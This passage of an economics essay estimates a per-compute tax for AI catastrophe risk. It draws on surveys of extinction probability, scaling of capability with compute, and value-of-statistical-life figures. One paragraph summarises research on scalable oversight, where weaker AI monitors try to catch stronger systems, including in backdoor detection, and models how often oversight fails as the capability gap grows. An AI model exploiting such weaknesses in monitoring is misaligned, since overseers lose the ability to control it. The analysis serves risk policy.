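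Respondents may also be reacting to the wording. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critic objected to the framing of the extinction question. The 2024 round's questions about automation show how much framing can matter. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. The two questions are close in meaning, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

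The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to the conditional question in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave one estimate for a world where AI progresses slowly and by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world where AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

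| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Same | 10% | 18.3% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Same | 10% | 10.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | not given |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Same | 10% | not given |

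Kauk asked the language models the AI Impacts question, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their agreement adds little evidence, as with the models Pinter asked. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

Anyone estimating risk from a survey has to choose between the median and the mean answer. Expected harm is proportional to probability, so someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. In the 2023 survey, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, so a tax based on the mean would be higher by the same factor. Someone who thinks the highest answers are mostly mistakes would prefer the median.

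AI specialists also disagree with superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the two groups' estimates differed by about a factor of ten, with the superforecasters lower. In the 2026 survey, however, superforecasters gave a median chance of 70% that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, against 62% for the experts. The groups disagree about how often such events would grow into something that kills much of humanity. Neither group's estimates settle the question, because superforecasters' records come from questions that resolved within a few years, and specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

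The surveys also define catastrophe very differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changed, where a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and the AI Impacts question covers extinction. A probability of roughly 10% appears in all three surveys, but the death tolls differ by a factor of thousands, so the estimator has to pair each probability with its own loss figure.

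Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and put it above 10% within a decade. Both volunteered their views, so their estimates are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

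The risk per tenfold increase in training compute, in percentage points, is the chance of arrival per tenfold multiplied by the chance of catastrophe. The middle column uses the expert panel's 10% for rapid progress. The 1% column is ten times lower, roughly the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates, and the 50% column uses Irving's figure.

| Arrival per tenfold | 1% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | 50% chance |
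|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points (Cotra's anchors) | 0.08 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 12 points (even chance of AGI by 2030) | 0.12 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 25 points (one anchor, four tenfolds) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The highest and lowest estimates in the table differ by a factor of about 150, mostly because of disagreement about how dangerous AGI is (the columns). Forecasts of the compute AGI needs (the rows) account for only a factor of three, so another such forecast would narrow the range much less than agreement on the danger would.

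The multiplication assumes that transformative AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. If they are right, transformative AI is more dangerous if it arrives at 10^28 operations than at 10^36, and the curve is steeper at the low end. The method also misses disasters that don't need transformative AI, such as somebody building a weapon with a weaker model.

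### From compute to capability to danger

A less direct approach starts from what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of software task they have a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while developers also used exponentially more compute.

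To separate compute from better algorithms, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. The relationship they fitted, with algorithms held fixed, is:

log(time horizon) = constant + 0.454 × log(training compute)

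Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8, so a system that manages one-hour tasks would manage tasks of nearly three hours. After an adjustment for how much data each model trained on, a single slope accounts for about 95% of the variation within the families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

Two model families are a small sample, and the researchers mostly did not run METR's software tasks on the models directly. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from other benchmarks. The trend also flattens at the largest sizes, and a curve fits slightly better than a straight line, so the next tenfold increase may bring less than a 2.8-fold gain.

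The number changes if "compute" includes experiments as well as training runs. OpenAI's total compute for both grew at almost the same rate as the time horizon between 2018 and 2025, so ten times the compute went with roughly ten times the horizon. Experiments contributed to the longer horizon by producing better algorithms.

Suppose, for illustration, that moving from day-long tasks (8 hours) to month-long ones (167 working hours) adds five percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. With algorithms fixed, that move takes about 2.9 tenfold increases in training compute, so each adds 1.7 points. The same move takes only about 1.3 tenfold increases in research compute, so each adds 3.8 points. Applying the first figure to all of a laboratory's research chips would underestimate their risk by more than half.

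In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, or cuts it by about 45% if researchers' labour also contributes to progress. OpenAI projects that its spending will flatten after about 2028, and on that path AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. A tax that slowed compute growth would delay capabilities in the same way. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI cannot keep improving its own algorithms without more chips. If it can, a tax would cause less delay.

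The next question is whether people can still control a more capable system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studies scalable oversight, which means using weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. It models oversight as a game between the two and gives each side an Elo rating, as in chess. The rating stays flat while a system is too weak to do the task, rises linearly with the system's general ability, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps. The paper fits this relationship to four games: Mafia, debate, detecting backdoors hidden in code, and a set of war games.

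Elo ratings turn a gap in ability into a probability of winning. A supervisor rated equal to the system it watches wins 50% of games, and one that is 100 points behind wins 36%, 200 points behind 24%, 300 points behind 15%, and 400 points behind 9%. Suppose the two start equal, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 100 points to the system's rating while the supervisor's stays the same. The first tenfold increase raises the chance that oversight fails by 14 percentage points, and the fourth raises it by 6. If the supervisor starts well ahead, the middle increases raise the risk more than the first or last ones. If the supervisor's compute grows by the same factor as the system's, the gap stays the same and the risk need not rise.

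The probability that failed oversight would lead to mass death is a matter of judgement. Failing to spot a backdoor in a game harms nobody, and there are no cases from which to estimate how often a real failure would end in catastrophe.

The 2026 expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. According to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that can do 20% of them. If AI in 2030 can do only about 20% of these tasks in the slow world but all of them in the rapid one, the rapid world has four more tenfold increases in effective compute, and each adds an average of 2 percentage points of risk.

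This is within the range of the earlier table, and it uses a difference in risk instead of total risk. It still depends on a loose match between two sets of definitions. The panel's slow world could also develop very capable AI after 2030, which would narrow the difference in risk but not the difference in 2030 compute. A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking experts how much the risk would rise if next year's largest training run were ten times bigger, but none of the surveys here did so.

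### Dividing an expert's total by total compute

The quickest method is to divide someone's overall probability of catastrophe by the amount of compute. If an expert says 10% and the largest run so far used 10^27 operations, the estimate is one in 10^28 per operation. But if risk rises by one percentage point with each tenfold increase in compute, an extra operation at that size adds a risk of 4.3 in 10^30, so the estimate is 23 times too high.

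The quick answer can just as easily be too low. The expert's 10% covers future advances in AI, so it should be divided by the compute developers will use before any disaster. If that is a run of 10^30 operations, the quick answer falls to one in 10^31, which is 43 times too small. Choosing the denominator means guessing how much compute a catastrophe would take, which Cotra's anchors were meant to estimate.

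Dividing an expert's total risk estimate by the right amount of compute still gives an average, which equals the slope only if every operation adds the same risk. The experts' totals are more useful for checking their estimates of the slope. If someone thinks each tenfold increase in training compute adds two percentage points of risk, and expects ten such increases, their total should be 20%. If they also estimate the total at 5%, their estimates are inconsistent.

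### Four curves with the same total risk

The shape of the risk curve matters as much as its height. Suppose risk rises by about four percentage points as the largest training run grows from 10^26 to 10^30 operations. That averages about one point per tenfold increase in compute, close to the middle of the estimates above. At least four differently shaped curves would produce this rise.

- On a linear curve, every operation adds the same risk.
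- A logarithmic curve adds the same risk with every tenfold, as Whitfill's relationship would if each doubling of the time horizon were equally dangerous.
- An S-shaped curve is flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again, as in the oversight games. The one here adds 4 × u² ÷ (1 + u²) points, where u is compute divided by 10^28.
- On a step curve, nothing happens until some threshold, here 3 × 10^28 operations, and then the risk jumps by the full four points.

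| Largest run (operations) | Linear | Logarithmic | S-shaped | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 10^27 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 10^28 | 0.04 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10^29 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 10^30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are percentage points of added risk. The linear curve is less neutral than it looks, because it puts 90% of the added risk in the last tenfold increase in training compute.

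The tax depends on the slope of the risk curve, which is how much risk each additional unit of compute adds. The next table gives the added risk, in chances in a billion, from increasing a training run of each size by 10^24 operations (about 560,000 GPU-hours).

| Largest run (operations) | Linear | Logarithmic | S-shaped | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 40 | 43,000 | 80 | 0 |
| 10^27 | 40 | 4,300 | 780 | 0 |
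| 10^28 | 40 | 430 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 10^29 | 40 | 43 | 8 | 0 |
| 10^30 | 40 | 4 | 0.008 | 0 |

At 10^27 operations, the correct charge for the same block could be zero or a hundred times the linear charge. Whether the charge per operation should rise or fall with the size of the run also depends on the curve. Mowshowitz's steeper tax on larger runs fits the lower half of the S-curve, where each block adds more risk than the last. On a logarithmic curve, the charge per operation should fall as runs get larger.

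The step curve has a marginal rate of zero at every size except the threshold, where one operation adds all four points. A tax on ordinary operations would therefore not reduce risk, while a rule against runs above 3 × 10^28 operations would prevent the whole increase. But setting that limit requires knowing where the threshold is. If an estimator thinks it is equally likely to lie in any of the four tenfold ranges between 10^26 and 10^30, each range has a one-in-four chance of containing the four-point jump, so it adds one point of expected risk. Averaging over the unknown threshold turns the step into the logarithmic curve, and the charge is positive everywhere in the range. The calculation from Cotra's anchors works the same way, since it treats transformative AI as a step whose location nobody knows.

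So the logarithmic curve is a reasonable default for someone who believes in thresholds but can't locate them, and a poor one for someone with evidence about where the danger starts. It needs an upper limit, because a risk that rises by one percentage point with each tenfold increase in compute would eventually exceed 100%. It also needs a lower limit, because otherwise the charge per operation would grow without bound as runs became smaller, and small runs such as a student's experiment would face the highest rates.

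A single price per operation fits this curve badly, even within one run. Suppose the record is 10^27 operations and a developer trains a model with 10^28, which adds one point of risk. Pricing the extra 9 × 10^27 operations at the curve's slope at the start of the run would charge the developer for 3.9 points, while using the slope at the end would charge for 0.39. A price per tenfold increase in compute avoids this problem. The developer would pay for the risk per tenfold increase times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the run's size to the old record, which is exactly one point here. A developer whose run broke no record would pay nothing.

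## Putting a money value on catastrophe and extinction

The other half of the rate formula is the loss figure, most of which is the value of human life. Governments already have a method for pricing small risks to life.

The figure has to be an average over disasters of very different sizes, weighted by how likely each is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this the conditional mean loss.

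Suppose 99 out of every 100 possible AI catastrophes would kill a million people and the other one would kill everyone. The average death toll would be 82 million, with extinction accounting for 81 million. A tax based on the typical catastrophe would be about 80 times too low. The money value assigned to extinction therefore matters even to someone who thinks extinction is the least likely catastrophe.

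### How economists price a small risk of death

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the value of a statistical life (VSL) with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The VSL is then $10 million. The EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

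Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death either by asking them or by looking at the choices they make. If a job with an extra one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,410 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it accept $14.1 million per expected death. US agencies rely mostly on wage studies like this and European agencies on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. The paper applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

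Current US values of a statistical life are higher than the $10 million that Jones uses. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the health department's figure as $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. Both departments raise their values with prices and real earnings, so part of the increase is inflation.

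An agency can also decline to use a money value. The EPA has left money values for health benefits out of recent analyses of air-pollution rules. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty. The objection applies to AI too, because a benefit left out for being uncertain counts as zero in the total.

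### From one million deaths to eight billion

For countries without good studies of their own, economists usually take a value from elsewhere and adjust it for income. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommends this method in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*:

VSL in country A = VSL in country B × (income in A ÷ income in B)^*e*

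Here *e* is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. With *e* at 1, the OECD's default, a country with a tenth of US income gets a tenth of the US value, or $1.41 million. The OECD also suggests trying 1.5 for poorer countries, which lowers that country's figure to about $450,000. Most of the underlying studies come from richer countries, so the poorer a country is, the more its figure depends on the choice of *e*.

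Estimates of the global average value of a statistical life differ by a factor of about three. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) puts the average for upper-middle-income countries, which is one way to represent a typical person, at $1.2 million. The OECD's population-weighted average is $2.7 million. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by World Health Organization staff, gives 3.76 million international dollars, a unit that adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

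| Who dies | Value per statistical life | Loss figure |
|---|---|---|
| One million Americans | $14.1 million | $14 trillion |
| The US population, 330 million | $14.1 million | $4.7 quadrillion |
| Everyone, 8.12 billion | $1.2 million | $9.7 quadrillion |
| Everyone | $2.7 million | $22 quadrillion |
| Everyone | $3.76 million (international) | $31 quadrillion |
| Everyone | $14.1 million | $114 quadrillion |

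A quadrillion is 10^15, so the third row is about $10^16. That is a convenient round figure for the people now alive, but it is at the low end. Multiplying Viscusi and Masterman's averages for all four income groups by rough populations gives about $14 quadrillion. High-income countries, with about a sixth of the world's people, account for roughly two-thirds of that total.

Many people will object to valuing deaths according to a country's income. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* puts the cost of COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2022 at $29.4 trillion with income-adjusted values and $75.8 trillion with the American value for every country. It defends the lower figure as a measure of what societies would pay to reduce risk, not of what a life is worth. The OECD allows that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries at once, such as climate policy. For extinction,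 using the global average for everyone gives the same total as adjusting country by country, but the choice matters for smaller disasters. With income-adjusted values, a million deaths would cost $14 trillion in the United States and, by Viscusi and Masterman's average for the poorest countries, $107 billion there.

### Why the figure exceeds the world's wealth

World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, so $10^16 is almost 90 years of it, more than humanity could pay to prevent its own extinction. The figure is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk, not the price of avoiding certain death.

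The difference is easy to calculate for one person. Suppose somebody consumes $56,000 a year, has a VSL of $10 million, and can pay for safety in equal amounts over ten years. Suppose also that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, so that somebody who consumes half as much values it four times as much. Jones makes this common assumption.

| Risk of death removed | Payment if the VSL stayed constant | Most the person would pay | Implied VSL |
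|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | $85,000 | $8.5 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $360,000 | $3.6 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $530,000 | $0.5 million |

Someone who has already given up nine-tenths of their income to reduce a risk will give up very little more, however large the remaining risk.

This objection to using a VSL for extinction matters somewhat when the question is how much to pay to remove the whole risk, but much less for a tax, which charges for one unit at a time. A block of compute that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction adds the same chance to each person's risk of death. Across the world that makes about eight expected deaths, worth $9.7 million at $1.2 million each. Even for a training run that adds a full percentage point, the correct loss in this example is only about 15% below the figure from the ordinary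 VSL. For a run that adds ten points, though, the ordinary VSL would overstate the loss almost threefold.

It is harder to say whether people would pay a proportionate amount for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. Wage studies measure risks thousands of times larger, and an individual would hardly notice a payment of a cent. The estimator has to assume that people would pay in proportion even for risks this small, as analysts already do in cost-benefit analysis of any pollutant that slightly endangers a large population.

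Extinction might also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, raises this possibility in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects his children, his friends and his country to carry on if he dies, so his wage premium doesn't measure what he would pay to save all of them. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher VSL for death by nuclear winter or engineered plague, as some agencies have recommended for cancer. The OECD advises against adjusting for the type of risk because there is too little evidence to determine how large the adjustment should be.

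Lashkari also lists outcomes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or a permanent concentration of power. A loss figure that counts only deaths leaves these out. The AI Impacts question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so an estimator who multiplies a probability from it by such a figure is applying the value of extinction to the chance of either outcome.

### Earlier attempts to value extinction

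In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, which he meant as a conservative figure. That is about $100,000 for each person alive at the time, far below any agency's VSL for Americans, and a seventeenth of the $10^16 above.

Posner used the figure to price a risk, much as a tax on compute would. Some people feared that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create a kind of matter that would destroy the planet. He calculated that if the yearly chance of this was one in ten million, the expected loss was $60 million a year, which belonged among the costs of running the machine. If extinction were valued at $10^16, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. As with AI, the probability was a matter of judgement, and the benefits of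 the accelerator's research were also hard to price.

Most economic models treat a disaster as a fall in consumption, as in a depression. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020) uses the VSL to convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption, so that a plague and a depression can go into the same calculation. As a rough illustration with Jones's numbers, if a life is worth 180 years of consumption, a 1% risk of death is worth 1.8 years of it. For somebody with 40 years left, that is like losing about 4.5% of their consumption for good. Martin and Pindyck find that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

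Their earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), shows that the amounts people would pay to avoid separate disasters do not simply add up. Under the same assumption about the value of a dollar as in the table above, if society would give up 20% of its consumption to avoid one catastrophe and 20% to avoid another, it would give up 33% to avoid both. Paying to avoid the first leaves society poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. A government that set separate tax rates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, each as if the others didn't exist, could therefore charge too much in total. The excess is small when each tax covers a small change in risk.

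### What Jones would spend to cut the risk

Jones applies the VSL to AI directly. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. The value can exceed a year's income because the VSL covers a whole remaining life of perhaps 40 years. Spreading the $100,000 over the 10 to 20 years before the risk arrives gives 5% to 10% of income a year. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that the response was the right size.

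The $100,000 is what removing the risk would be worth. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model a person can consume their income or spend some of it on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep spending until the last dollar's worth of lost consumption equals the gain from a slightly better chance of surviving. Rearranged, this condition is:

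*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for a VSL of $10 million. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so a little under 2% of income should go to safety.

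Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so Jones also solves the model in full. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $4.4 trillion a year in the United States, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains |
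|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The last row triples the loss by adding a future population the size of today's, with each future life valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The other rows exclude people not yet born.

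To test how much the result depends on these assumptions, Jones ran ten million simulations, randomly drawing the risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where it was zero fell to 12.8%.

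The best amount to spend on safety is zero when the first dollar reduces risk too little to be worth spending. In the baseline, the first dollar returns about $3. If spending were five times less effective, the first dollar would return only 60 cents, and people would do better to consume everything. The simulation results therefore mostly reflect how often Jones's chosen ranges make safety spending effective. Nobody has measured that effectiveness, and Jones acknowledges that his ranges are guesses.

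A tax on compute doesn't need the effectiveness figure, because it charges for the risk that compute adds whether or not there is a good way to spend the revenue. It can still use Jones's estimate of the loss. His $10 million per person falls to $7.5 million when the risk arrives ten years later, because the average person then has 30 years left instead of 40, and discounting at 1% a year reduces it to $6.8 million. For 330 million Americans, that comes to $2.2 quadrillion, about half the total using the current agency value.

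### How much risk growth could justify

Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), examines how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is then worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Lashkari, who compares the 2024 and 2025 models, puts a year of life today at about $250,000, or six times consumption, which implies that society should start using AI.

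When it should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number usually written as θ. When θ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of someone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| θ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction accepted |
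|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

When θ is 2, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a person's life. Someone offered unlimited consumption forever in exchange for a one-time risk of extinction should refuse if that risk is above about 14%. When θ is 1, there is no such limit, and enough wealth justifies almost any risk.

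Lashkari notes that θ also determines how fast the VSL rises with income, and that studies find an income elasticity of the VSL between 0.5 and 1. This implies a θ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, well below the 2 in Jones's 2025 baseline. If the elasticity is exactly 1, as the OECD and the US health department assume, the value of a year of life stays at six times consumption however rich people become. People in the 2024 model would stop running AI only if that ratio reached ten, so they would keep running it until it killed them.

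I wouldn't take that as a recommendation, because the studies compare people within the ordinary range of incomes and can't show how somebody 50 times richer would value another year of life. But someone who scales the VSL across countries with an income elasticity of 1, and then uses a θ of 2 to argue that growth isn't worth the risk, is making incompatible assumptions about the same quantity.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher consumption does, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Without discounting, a person with 40 years left, who would have 80 if AI cured most diseases, would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise reads Jones as finding that growth outweighs the risk only with near-logarithmic utility or large gains in life expectancy.

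Customers pay for most of the gains from AI, so these gains don't reduce the tax, but they can increase it. If AI makes people richer and longer-lived, an extinction after those gains would destroy more than one today. Jones leaves the gains out of his $10 million baseline and calls the omission conservative.

### Counting only one country's citizens

A national government may count only losses to the people it represents. If foreigners' lives are valued at income-adjusted rates, the United States accounts for $4.7 quadrillion of the $10^16 global loss, or nearly half, with only 4% of the world's population. Restricting the tax to domestic losses would then cut it by about half. If foreigners' lives are valued the same as American lives, the global loss is about 25 times the domestic loss.

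Shulman and Thornley show that the domestic figure alone justifies a lot of spending. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that an American is as likely to die in it as anyone else, a chance of at least 5 in 9. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade.

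- If the package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range in 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

They think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, so the result hardly depends on children born in the next decade.

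The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, as they say, and the conservative case fails if the true effect is less than about two-thirds of that. Their argument is strongest as a reply to people who think only concern for the distant future could justify large sums.

If every country counts only harm to its own citizens, each sets its rate too low. Suppose human extinction would cost each of two countries $5 quadrillion, and a training run in either country adds a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Each country would charge its own developers $5 million for a run that does $10 million of expected harm. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included damage to foreigners in its social cost of carbon, the US government's estimate of the harm from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. They also note that countries could agree to share the cost of measures that none would fund alone.

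### People who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If humanity could survive another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, there would be 100 trillion future people. At $1.2 million each, their lives would be worth about $10^20, roughly ten thousand times the value for people alive now. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that losing these lives is the main reason to prevent extinction.

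Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on the view that failing to create future generations is an overwhelming moral loss. Many people don't hold this view, and anyone who does should accept almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. A government acting on it would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for things like underground colonies where trained residents waited to rebuild civilisation. They think voters would vote such a government out. They also think governments could get most of the reduction in risk without relying on this view, because the cheapest measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones add less.

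Instead, they would count future people to the extent that citizens now alive are willing to pay to benefit them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges, which mainly benefit later generations. People might be willing to pay more if they thought about it more. In one survey they cite, the share of respondents who considered extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

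This seems the right approach for setting a tax, because a Pigouvian rate is based on what people would pay to avoid a harm, and future generations can't be asked. But it makes the loss figure depend on public opinion, which can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The weight given to future people is closely tied to discounting, which means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Agencies discount partly because money invested today would grow. Kearsley calculates that a 40-year-old American can expect to live another 40.7 years, which are worth 23.1 years when discounted at 3%. Dividing the global value of $1.2 million by 23.1 gives about $52,000 for a year of one person's life, or $4.2 × 10^14 for a year of everyone's life. The next table adds up all future years, assuming that the population and the value of a year stay constant.

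| Discount rate | Value of all future human life | Compared with $10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.4 × 10^16 | 1.4 times |
| 1% | $4.2 × 10^16 | 4 times |
| 0.1% | $4.2 × 10^17 | 42 times |
| Zero, for a million years | $4.2 × 10^20 | 42,000 times |

At a 3% discount rate, counting every future human being adds less than half to the loss, because people born a century from now count for about a twentieth as much as people alive today. Applying that rate gives future lives very little weight, even if the analyst means to value them equally. Kearsley expects the VSL to grow by 1.117% a year as incomes rise, which lowers the effective rate on future lives from 3% to a little under 2%.

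The discount rate also determines how much the timing of the disaster matters. A catastrophe in ten years counts for 74% of its full value at 3% a year and 51% at 7%. One in fifty years counts for 23% at the lower rate and 3% at the higher. The US government has told its agencies to use both rates, so loss figures calculated under the rules could differ by a factor of almost seven for a disaster in the 2070s.

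Some philosophers and economists reject discounting future well-being just because it comes later, but accept a discount for the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it. Under this approach, a 1% yearly risk of extinction justifies a 1% yearly discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom: Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It* (2025) argues that the prospect of extinction always makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. Expecting to die also makes people impatient, but having children can partly offset that effect. The higher the extinction risk from sources a compute tax can't change, the fewer expected future years a safer training run would protect.

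### When the expected loss has no limit

So far the loss has been a large but finite number. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the loss from some catastrophes may have no finite value, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The expected loss depends on how quickly outcomes get worse compared with how quickly they become less likely. Suppose again that θ is 2, so that cutting consumption to a tenth multiplies the value of a dollar by a hundred. In the next table, each outcome is ten times worse than the one before but only five times less likely. Losses are in units of the well-being that today's consumption provides in a year.

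| Consumption falls to | Loss of well-being | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 9 | 1% | 0.09 |
| A hundredth | 99 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| A thousandth | 999 | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| A ten-thousandth | 9,999 | 0.008% | 0.8 |

Each row adds twice as much as the one above, so the total grows without limit. If each outcome were twenty times less likely than the one before, the contributions would shrink and the total would be finite. A probability distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme outcomes falls off slowly, as it does in the table.

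Weitzman expected fat tails because data are scarce. With only a few observations, we also have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes, and uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. He then showed that society would pay an unlimited amount today to guarantee itself a little more consumption in the future. To get a finite answer, the analyst has to assume a minimum below which consumption can't fall, and the answer depends heavily on the minimum chosen. We have less data on AI catastrophes than on the climate, so the argument seems to apply more strongly to AI.

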